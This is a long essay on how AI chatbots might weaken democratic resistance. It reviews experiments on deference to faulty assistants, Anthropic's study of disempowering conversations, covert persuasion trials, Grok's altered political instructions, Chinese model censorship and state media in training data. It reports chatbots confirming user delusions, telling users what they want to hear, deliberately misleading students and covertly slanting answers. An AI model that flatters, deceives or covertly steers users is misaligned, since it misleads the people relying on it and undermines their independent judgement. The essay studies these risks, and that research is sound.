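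In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They overruled 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, about twice as many as people without payment or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, which suggests they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

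This group still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Participants were right 64.2% of the time without AI, but only 45.5% of the time when the chatbot had been instructed to give a wrong answer. The chatbot was right half the time, which made it less accurate than they were on their own, and the feedback gave them a chance to notice this. But they had only seven puzzles in which to notice, and most had probably had better experiences with ChatGPT before the experiment.

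### Whether money or feedback helps

The third experiment combined payment with feedback, so it doesn't show which made people more careful. Marcoccia and colleagues varied only the payment. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them answer "I don't know". They chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

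In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In the versions with no money at stake, people with AI got about 9% of the questions right and those without it got 27.5%, so some must have dropped correct answers in favour of the AI's wrong ones. One experiment also measured confidence, which averaged 76 out of 100 for people with AI and 30 for those without it. When people won ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one, they consulted the AI a little less and got somewhat more right, but they still declined to answer no more than 8% of the questions. People behaved in much the same way when the AI's advice appeared without their asking for it, as it does above many search results.

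Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But whether it was sensible depends on what the participants knew, and they had no particular reason to suspect that someone had picked the questions to defeat the AI. It is still striking that they said "I don't know" less often, since most people must realise that chatbots sometimes make things up.

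Jones and colleagues had students discuss five questions with an AI, and told only some of them the correct answer after each conversation. The AI was either right about all of the first four questions or wrong about all of them. On the fifth, it argued against an answer that the student had given confidently and correctly. Among students who were told the correct answers, the AI persuaded 67% if it had been right on the earlier questions and 21% if it had been wrong. Among the other students, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

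The students without feedback could recognize some bad arguments. When the AI contradicted them during the first four questions, they accepted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But doubting one answer did not make them trust the AI less on the next question.

### What people hand over in real conversations

People might be more careful with their own lives than with film trivia. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with the chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

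The paper defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Its example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above the environment when they don't really see it that way, or draft a public comment for them that misstates their position.

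Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues measured "disempowerment potential", meaning how much opportunity a conversation created for one of these things to happen. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe cases included Claude confirming a user's delusion about a government plot (beliefs), a user systematically handing moral judgement to Claude (values), and a user handing over many decisions in different parts of life (actions).

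According to Anthropic's summary of the research, severe potential occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for values and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the rate for beliefs, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about society and culture, but fewer than 1% of those about software.

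The rates of severe cases are approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so the model could still have often confused moderate cases with severe ones. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they cannot say how many people were involved. A few heavy users could account for many of the cases.

Conversations with the potential for disempowerment also don't necessarily harm the user. Sharma and colleagues compare them with visits to a doctor, who controls the prescription and explains the illness. Every such visit has the potential for disempowerment, but a good doctor leaves the patient better off. The researchers looked for signs of actual harm too. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had apparently ended relationships or confronted people because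 of them. In 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Both figures could be too low, since people who regret following advice may never return to the chat to mention it. But even these cases are unconfirmed, because nobody interviewed the users.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, probably because Claude gave them the verdict or script they wanted when they asked "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?" People also like being agreed with, and they often rate a conversation before they have lived with the consequences. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, but it stayed above average when there were signs that they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they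 still believed them. These ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and they don't show whether the same users would have liked a less directive answer just as much.

In these rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. The cause is unknown. People were discussing personal subjects more often, but the rate also rose within those subjects. Anthropic had released new models shortly before the sharpest increase, but a release alone doesn't explain a rise that took several months. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Better models may also have drawn fewer complaints about basic failures, which would make troubling personal conversations a larger share of the feedback even if they didn't become more common overall.

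Anthropic stresses in its summary that users weren't passively manipulated, because they asked for these judgements and mostly accepted them without argument. They were more like the people Kant described, who let pastors and doctors judge for them, than like the Lydians whom Cyrus distracted. Most wanted help with their private lives, though some asked Claude for moral verdicts on public figures and institutions.

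### When deferring is rational

Kant would have disapproved of these users, but many later philosophers are more forgiving. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done or checked all the work alone. If knowing something required examining all the evidence oneself, nobody would know what the paper had established. Hardwig concluded that people can have good reason to believe a claim because they have good reason to think an expert has the evidence for it, and that insisting on thinking for oneself in such cases can be irrational.

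Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that people should sometimes let an authority's belief replace their own reasons on a question, rather than weigh it as one more reason. They should do this when they have good grounds to think the authority is more likely than they are to reach the truth.

Deferring to an adviser can make sense when the adviser is more accurate. Suppose an adviser gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, a listener would get 70 right alone, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 34 questions, and the adviser will be right on 27 of those. The listener would score 90 by always deferring, but only 70 by keeping their own answer in every disagreement.

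Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be the best policy when the system is better than its user, and Sharma and colleagues say that deference is not in itself disempowering. The experiments with faulty assistants don't refute these claims, because the researchers deliberately made the assistants unreliable.

But Hardwig attached conditions to the philosophical argument. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), he held that an expert must be truthful and conscientious as well as competent, and must know the limits of that competence. Competence is the easiest of these to judge from a track record. Suppose the adviser still gets 90 questions right, but its owner profits from all ten of its errors. A listener who defers still scores 90, but is wrong whenever that suits the owner. The listener couldn't detect this from the adviser's excellent record on recipes and tax forms.

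Jones and colleagues' results suggest that people would find this kind of deception hard to detect. In one experiment, the researchers instructed an assistant to mislead students, and it argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations. After getting feedback on it, the students noticed that it was often wrong, but rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale. Deception would be even harder to spot in politics, where feedback is slow and unclear.

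People can reasonably accept answers they haven't checked if someone competent and independent can check them and has a reason to. A patient who can't assess a diagnosis can ask for a second opinion, and physicists can rely on rival laboratories that are eager to find mistakes. For AI systems, that would mean outsiders testing what the systems tell people on contested subjects and publishing the results, and users having alternatives. If the company or government that runs a system can prevent this, users may find the system as good as before and have no way to know when it starts to mislead them.

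## How far can those who control an AI system influence its users?

The fourth claim in the chain is that someone who controls an AI system uses people's acceptance of its answers to influence them. This is a political danger if the controller can choose what users hear about taxes, wars or candidates, and if this changes what they think. A wrong answer about the price of a ball, by contrast, gives nobody power over the person who accepts it.

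Those who control an AI system can influence its users in three ways. The first is open persuasion, in which the system plainly argues for one side in conversation. The second is covert slanting, in which the system biases its answers without telling the user, for instance by adding a criticism of a policy to advice about something else. The third is selection, which determines what users see through the questions the system refuses, the sources it searches and the facts it leaves out.

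Developers choose a model's training data, search tools and system prompt, and can use all three to influence users. The system prompt is the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a paper on what users think of these prompts, points out that they can change at any time without users seeing it. Governments can order domestic developers to keep their models off certain subjects. They can also influence foreign systems by publishing large amounts of text online that developers then use for training. Political campaigns can pay to use a model to argue their case.

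Advertisers could do the same for their products. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, expects them to use simulated salespeople that appear in smart glasses, draw out a customer's doubts in conversation, and then persuade the customer to buy. He doesn't think selling people a bigger lunch this way threatens society, but he warns that the same technique could deliver propaganda. This is a forecast, and the evidence on developers and governments is much better.

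### Open persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled, highly motivated human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research and a chance to win £1,000.

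The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did. The AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In another experiment, canvassers and an AI asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. The canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by 21 pence.

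The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more checkable claims changed opinions more, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. Someone with a weak case could therefore still persuade people by making a large number of claims.

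Most of the effect wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donations experiment, there was no detectable difference after four and a half months.

The paper also describes how an AI's developer would keep some power even if every campaign could use the same AI, because the developer could still decide which positions it will argue for. Two parties might pay the same price for the system and find that it argues persuasively for one but refuses to help the other.

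### Eight weeks of covert argument

People in persuasion experiments have agreed to discuss a policy that someone else picked. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people who had not agreed to such a discussion. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for ordinary purposes. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups kept an ordinary chatbot, but at the end, people in one of them each had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

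Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. If a survey question about paying everyone $1,500 a month had been a vote, the covert argument would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The margin of error on the 1-point estimate runs from 1.6 points in the opposite direction to 3.7 points in the intended one, so the true effect could be zero.

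The covert chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of its conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even though the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to create openings. They had picked basic income because it connects easily with work and money. Abortion came up in only 0.04% of conversations. When the chatbot did raise basic income, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Some users' habits created more than twice as many openings as others', but those users didn't change their minds any more than the rest did.

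Timing explains part of the gap between 1 and 21 points. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect right after it ended, but they measured the effect of the covert remarks when many of them were weeks old. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for a covert remark in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was about 0.10 standard deviations. That is three times the average but still far below 0.36, and those people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

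These results are strong evidence against the common fear that a company could change millions of minds by quietly editing its chatbot's instructions, when the subject is one users seldom discuss. They are less reassuring about subjects that users raise themselves, where a slanted answer can evidently change opinions. During the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was told to be favourable with some and balanced with others. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times as much as the covert argument about basic income, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

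How often people ask AI about politics depends on how broadly politics is defined. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when nearly 6% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and only 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

### Grok's changing instructions

The clearest cases of a company changing its chatbot's political answers involve Grok, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users noticed an instruction in Grok's publicly visible system prompt to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that a co-founder blamed an employee for adding it without asking, and that xAI quickly removed it. Three months later, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.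 xAI called this an unauthorised change and promised to publish its prompts (Kachwala, 2025, *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments*).

If xAI's account is right, individual employees were responsible for those acts. Musk openly supported the changes that followed in the summer. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning". New England Public Media (2025) reports that Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns.

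The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under xAI's successive instructions. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*). About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues (New York Times, quoted in FlowingData, 2025). A version of Grok for businesses, which ran without these instructions, answered much more neutrally, so the instructions probably caused most of the slant.

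Changing the instructions was quick and easy but clumsy. After xAI told Grok to be "politically incorrect", Grok praised Hitler, and the company apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction. Retraining a model is slower, but users can't detect it by reading a published prompt. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July and found that Grok's answers about abortion had changed substantially, including how often it took a position with conservative users. The audit doesn't show why. The July version's answers about guns also mirrored the views on abortion that users had expressed, which no other system's did. That looks more like telling users what they want to hear than steering them all towards Musk's opinions.

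These cases are evidence that an owner can change a chatbot's politics overnight and is sometimes willing to, but they don't establish that Grok's users changed their minds.

### Voting advice and the sources behind it

In October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in 479 American races and told them to name one candidate. When they picked a major-party candidate, Grok 4.7 chose the Republican about 92% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat about 97% of the time. Grok refused to choose in about a quarter of its answers and GPT in about a fifth, according to the figures in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, a Taiwanese news report (林, 2026).

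Convovo tested the models through the interface for software developers. The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question, and OpenAI objected that the test doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Nobody has shown that either company wanted its model to favour a party.

The sources the models found when searching the web may explain some of the difference. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) says that a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. When Convovo turned search off and supplied the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times it was asked in 441 of the 479 races. Because both conditions changed at once, the test can't isolate the effect of the sources.

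Slanted content from one company's AI system can also reach people who only use a rival's chatbot, if that chatbot cites it. Grok, xAI's language model, writes an encyclopedia called Grokipedia. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) reports that AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026, five months after its launch. Where Wikipedia neutrally records that Ohio's governor signed an abortion law, Grokipedia introduces him as a "longstanding pro-life advocate". *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that Grokipedia relied more on questionable sources than Wikipedia did, particularly in articles about elected officials and controversial topics. Some Grokipedia articles cited conversations with Grok.

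### What Chinese models won't discuss

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, forbid content that incites subversion or undermines national unity. They also require providers whose services could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment before release. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, many times each. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese model BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36% and Ernie Bot 32%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time.

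Some of the answers were false, which is worse than a refusal because a user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. Liu Xiaobo won the Nobel Peace Prize while the Chinese government held him in prison, but one Chinese model described him as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

Pan and Xu caution that they compared existing models and can't prove that regulation caused the difference. But their results are consistent with that explanation. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive questions, and ChatGLM, the one Chinese model released before the rules took effect, refused only 10% of the time. Censorship also varies a good deal between Chinese companies. *R1dacted* (2025), which examined censorship in DeepSeek's R1, reports only 13 clear refusals from Alibaba's QwQ-32B across 10,030 sensitive prompts. Some models from outside China also censor. In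 *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often when asked about political figures in Russian.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models the same request set in China, a foreign country or an invented place. Chinese models refused much more often when it was set in China. Whether a request would help people act together affected their refusals more than whether it criticised the government, and they resisted helping to organise even peaceful rallies in support of the government. La Boétie's unbroken subjects were harmless to the sultan because they didn't know of one another. A chatbot that won't help people organise keeps them apart in a similar way, even if it changes no one's opinion. This is epistemic interference, the erosion of people's ability to understand events and coordinate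 in their own interest.

### State media in the training data

A government can influence a chatbot that it neither owns nor regulates. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in a large public collection of web text used for training overlapped heavily with articles scripted or approved by the Chinese state. That was 1.64% of the Chinese documents, or about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain leaders and institutions, the share reached almost 24%.

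The researchers then trained a small open model further on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, nearly 80% of its answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Training on other Chinese text had a weaker effect. Commercial models' answers were consistent with their having been trained on such material. When GPT-3.5 answered political questions about China in both Chinese and English, human judges rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to the government in 75% of cases. Across 37 countries whose language is spoken mainly within their borders, models tended to give more favourable answers about governments that controlled their press more tightly.

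Waight and colleagues admit that each result has other possible explanations and that nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the commercial models were trained on. They think the influence so far has probably been unintentional, since the governments were writing for people. But their results give governments a reason to start writing text to influence AI models. Co-author Solomon Messing later repeated the main tests on newer models and found that the bias persisted.

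Speakers of smaller languages may be more exposed to state influence, because there is less other text in their languages to dilute what the state publishes. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur. Developers can filter such material out. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering out Russian propaganda, and cites an audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated a Russian network's false stories in about a third of their responses. But whoever designs a filter also chooses what the model learns from, and users have to trust them.

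### One adviser and 1,001 voters

Influence over a minority can matter a great deal if they all make the same mistake. Suppose 1,001 people vote on two options, one of which is better, and each independently picks the better one with probability 0.55. On average about 551 choose it, with a standard deviation of about 16. A majority needs only 501, so it is right about 99.9% of the time. The majority is much more reliable than any single voter because the voters' errors mostly cancel out. The French mathematician Condorcet made this argument for majorities in 1785.

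If 100 of them instead always follow the same adviser, who is wrong on this question, the 501 correct votes needed for a majority must all come from the other 901 people, who supply about 496 on average. The chance that the majority is right falls to about 37%, because the better side loses about 55 votes and had only about 50 to spare.

Competition between advisers changes the result, as the table shows.

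| What the 100 followers do | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Judge for themselves | 99.9% |
| All follow one wrong adviser | 37% |
| 80 follow a wrong adviser, 20 a right one | 84% |
| 50 follow a wrong adviser, 50 a right one | 99.9% |

The two advisers in the last row cancel each other out. Grok and GPT agreed in fewer than 10% of Convovo's races, so they would mostly cancel out too if they had equal numbers of obedient followers. Adding advisers also helps if they make their mistakes independently. With a single adviser who is right 55% of the time, like the voters, the majority is right about 72% of the time. With ten such advisers, each with ten followers, the majority is right about 99% of the time. If all ten learned from the same state media or cite the same encyclopedia, they may behave more like a single adviser.

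Deferring to a good adviser can make sense for each of the 100 voters and still make the majority less accurate. If the single adviser is right 90% of the time, each follower does far better than they would alone, but the majority is right only about 94% of the time.

The example's result depends on its assumptions. If each voter were right 60% of the time instead of 55%, the majority would still be right 99.7% of the time despite the wrong adviser. Real voters share errors through parties and newspapers, so even without the adviser their majority would be right less than 99.9% of the time. Many elections are also about values, where no option is simply correct. And few people obey a chatbot every time. Сизов (2026) reports in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* that only 8% of Americans told the Pew Research Center they use chatbots for election information, and most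 of them wanted to know where candidates stood. A covert campaign that moved the whole electorate by one point, as in Velez and colleagues' estimate, would lower each voter's chance of being right from 55% to 54%, and the majority would still be right 99.4% of the time.

### Fading, resistance, detection and switching

Even a small effect can change many people's minds if a system has enough users. One percent of a billion users is ten million people, though they live in different countries and vote on different things. In an electorate of 150 million, if 8% consulted a slanted chatbot and one in a hundred of those changed sides, 120,000 people would switch their votes. That could decide a very close election but not most elections.

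Effects that fade within months can still last until polling day. A chatbot that people use daily could plausibly keep renewing them, though little evidence supports this so far. In Velez and colleagues' weekly surveys, the covert effect showed no clear sign of building up over the eight weeks.

People can also resist a system they think is biased. Users of the covert chatbot rated it as more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were less keen to go on using it, but the differences were only about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. These users trusted the chatbot as much as the control group did. They also knew the study might expose them to persuasion, a warning ordinary users don't get. A company that wanted larger effects would have to argue more forcefully, which users would notice much more easily.

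Covert slanting has to appear in the answers, so outsiders can detect it by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions. This worked quickly with Grok, where the changes were crude and many people were watching. Subtler slants take longer to confirm. Waight and colleagues, for example, ran their original tests in 2023 and 2024 and published them in 2026. Refusals are harder to count than deleted posts, because only the person who asked sees them. If answers depend on who is asking, as Grok's did, a tester has to impersonate many kinds of users to find the slant.

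People can switch to another chatbot once they know theirs is slanted. But *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, a paper on Brazilian politics, describes language models as having become the default in search engines, so many people now read AI answers without having picked a provider. Leaving a default takes effort, and people may not bother if the slant is small. Switching helps less in China, because the government began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023 and the same regulator oversees the domestic alternatives.

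## Do comfort and distraction make people less willing to resist?

The fifth claim in the chain is that comfort and distraction reduce people's wish to object. This can happen even to people with sound judgement, like the contented power-station engineer.

*Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an essay in Georgetown Security Studies Review, applies this claim to AI. It argues that AI-generated clips are easier to digest than investigative journalism or political debate, so they could keep people busy with trivia while authoritarians gather power largely unopposed. It cites Orwell, Huxley and the media critic Neil Postman rather than measurements. Most existing measurements concern older comforts, such as television and cash payments.

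Entertainment could make people less willing to resist by making a bad situation easier to bear, or by filling evenings they would otherwise spend at clubs and meetings, where they learn to act together. Material benefits could give people something to lose, or make them grateful to whoever provides them. But money also buys free time, bus fares and some independence from an employer, which all help people take part in politics. Distraction works faster and doesn't have to make anyone happier. Someone furious about a factory explosion on Monday may never join a protest if everyone around her is talking about something else by Wednesday.

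### Television in East Germany and Italy

The best evidence that entertainment can reconcile people to a dictatorship comes from East Germany. West German broadcasts reached most of the country, but hills and distance cut off most of the district around Dresden. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller 2009) used this difference in reception to estimate how the broadcasts affected public opinion. It drew on a survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, which an East German youth research institute conducted between November 1988 and February 1989. The institute used unmarked questionnaires and a sealed urn to encourage honest answers. In the Dresden district, 64% said they never watched West German television, compared with only 2% in the other seven districts, where 65% said they watched it every day.

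Kern and Hainmueller compared people by where they lived, because people who disliked the regime were presumably keener to watch Western channels, which would make a simple comparison of viewers and non-viewers misleading. They then adjusted for people who would have watched, or not watched, wherever they lived. For example, if support for the regime were 0.13 points higher where the signal reached, and reception turned 62% of people into viewers, the estimated effect of watching on those people would be 0.13 divided by 0.62, or about 0.21 points.

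The actual estimates were close to that. On a four-point scale, watching West German television raised agreement with statements such as "I feel closely attached to East Germany" by about 0.2 to 0.26 points, or 11 to 15% by Kern and Hainmueller's calculation. It also raised satisfaction with leisure activities by 0.4 points on a five-point scale, which suggests that people liked the regime a little better because their evenings were less dull. Viewers may also have felt slightly less attached to West Germany, perhaps after seeing its crime and unemployment on the news, but that difference could be due to chance.

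The method works only if Dresden was otherwise much like the rest of the country. Kern and Hainmueller found nothing unusual about its housing, consumption, pollution or votes in 1946, and East Germans moved so rarely that few can have relocated for better reception. Exit visa applications provide some supporting evidence from people's behaviour. People could lose their jobs for applying, so an application was a serious sign of discontent. Within the Dresden district, counties without reception averaged 6.0 applications per 1,000 residents between 1985 and 1988, while those with at least partial reception averaged 2.8. There were only 16 counties, though, and the pattern was less consistent across the country. East Berlin had excellent reception but the second-highest application rate of the eight districts in 1988.

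The regime was slow to see any advantage in this. In the 1960s its youth squads tore down aerials that pointed west. By the late 1980s, residents of Weissenberg, a town with poor reception, had illegally put up a satellite dish, and the mayor and local party officials asked the state to leave it alone. They wrote that people had become "much more content" and had withdrawn all their applications to leave. The officials wanted to keep the dish, so they had a reason to exaggerate. The Politburo largely legalised private dishes in August 1988. The regime had come to tolerate entertainment that someone else provided, whereas Cyrus had planned to pacify people.

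Fifteen months later the Berlin Wall fell. Leipzig, home of the Monday demonstrations that helped bring down the regime, was in a district with good reception. Kern later compared matched counties with and without West German television and, according to an excerpt on the politics blog The Monkey Cage (2011), found no support for the common view that it had helped the protests spread. The broadcasts apparently did little to start the revolution, but making people a fifth of a point happier with the government did not prevent it either.

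In Italy, entertainment television seems to have made some people less engaged without making them obedient. Silvio Berlusconi's Mediaset network reached about half of Italians in 1985 and nearly all of them by 1990. It broadcast soap operas, cartoons, sport and quiz shows, with no news programmes until 1991. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2017) compared similar towns that received the channels earlier or later because of the surrounding terrain. When Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994, his party did about 1 percentage point better in the towns with early access, and the advantage lasted for five elections. The advantage was close to 10 points among people who were under 10 or at least 55 when the channels arrived.

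The older viewers had grown attached to the network and went on to watch its news, which favoured Berlusconi. The children, as adults, scored lower on literacy and numeracy tests, took less interest in politics and joined fewer voluntary associations. This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that entertainment caused a lasting loss of civic will. But Angelucci and De Sio (2023), in *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV*, dispute the explanation that the programmes dulled viewers' minds. They found that early access had affected people's values even more than their political attitudes, and they argue that the programmes promoted particular values.

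On either account, these viewers kept voting. In 2013 the advantage for Berlusconi's party disappeared, and the towns with early access leaned instead towards the Five Star Movement, which attacked the whole political establishment. A ruler who wanted docile subjects would not want that result. Nobody seems to have planned the political effect. According to several of his associates, Berlusconi did not intend to enter politics until 1992 or 1993, so he was taking advantage of an audience he had built for other reasons.

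Neither case applies neatly to AI. East Germans had few restaurants, cinemas or clubs, so a few extra television channels greatly improved their evenings. Anyone with a smartphone already has more entertainment than they could ever watch, so AI-generated video may add little. AI companions might matter more if people talked to them instead of going out, because they would spend less time with others they could organise with, but this is speculation.

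### Distraction in China

The Chinese government appears to use distraction most when people might gather. In December 2014 an anonymous blogger published emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, an urban district of about 470,000 people. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) analyzes 43,757 social media posts found in those emails, nearly all written by government employees posing as ordinary citizens. About 80% of the posts were cheerleading, such as praise for revolutionary martyrs or patriotic slogans. Almost none argued with the government's critics, although journalists and scholars had assumed that such posts did.

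The posts came in bursts, often around events that could bring crowds onto the streets. After riots in Shanshan, in the Xinjiang region, the district circulated an email about them at 5.30 p.m. By 8 p.m. it was reporting hundreds of new posts on subjects such as local economic development and President Xi Jinping's "China Dream". King and colleagues estimate that officials across China wrote 448 million such posts in 2013, and that these made up about one in every 178 posts on commercial sites. They extrapolated from a single district, so the estimate could be far off.

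King and colleagues infer from the posts' timing and content that the government aimed to distract people from collective action. They think it tolerates a good deal of criticism as long as nobody organises, and uses the criticism to learn how local officials are doing. The Chinese chatbots that resisted helping with rallies, even ones supporting the government, fit the same pattern. The study is good evidence that a government has tried to pacify people, but King and colleagues could not measure whether the posts distracted anybody.

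People may also ignore politics without propagandists encouraging them to. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities and gave a randomly chosen group 18 months of free access to software for bypassing internet censorship, which normally cost $25 a month. Only 55% of the students given just the software activated it, while 86% of those who won a free video streaming account activated theirs within a week.

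The students who used the software regularly spent about 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, but almost none of that time on blocked news sites. More than half of the time went to Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Encryption hid what they looked at there, so they may have come across more politics than the records show. They didn't go looking for news about the government, even though about 69% of the participants did not completely trust it at the start.

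This lack of interest was easy to change. Chen and Yang encouraged another randomly chosen group to read foreign news for four months. Newsletters describing the sites had little effect, but quizzes that paid $2.50 for answers found on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition raised reading time from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week. Much of the increase lasted after the payments stopped, and about 23% of these students paid to keep the software when the experiment ended. They had apparently underestimated how much they would value the news.

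Reading it also changed their views. *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from SCCEI, a research centre at Stanford, reports that these students trusted the government 21% less than students without access did, and were 64% more likely to plan on graduate school abroad. But they were no more likely to protest or otherwise confront the government. The information made them more discontented, and they responded by planning to leave. Students at elite universities have unusually good opportunities to leave and a lot to lose by protesting, so other people might react differently.

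Taking a comfort away can provoke more resistance than providing it prevents. East German officials set off mass protests when they ordered the removal of a satellite dish that served 4,000 households in Marienberg. When China suddenly blocked Instagram in September 2014, many users got software to restore it and then visited other blocked sites for the first time, according to research by William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts that Chen and Yang cite. A government that pacifies people with entertainment therefore has to keep supplying it.

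### Does cash keep people quiet?

Experiments so far mostly show that regular payments either don't change how politically active people are or make them slightly more active. Critics of a basic income sometimes call it a bribe to keep people quiet while others take power. If they are right, the payments should make people less active.

In one of the most direct tests, Finland paid 2,000 randomly selected unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018, whether or not they looked for work. Salomo Hirvonen, Jerome Schafer and Janne Tukiainen checked official voting records and found that the payments raised turnout in local elections by about 3 percentage points. Recipients would have received roughly the same amount in basic unemployment benefits, so the effect probably came from dropping the conditions and paperwork rather than from extra money. In an American experiment where the money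 was the main change, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. David Broockman and colleagues found little effect on political participation.

Payments might take longer than that to change people. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina has shared casino profits among its members since the 1990s. Randall Akee and colleagues found that the money did not change how often parents voted, but children from the poorer families voted more as adults. This is the opposite of what happened to the Italian children who grew up with Mediaset.

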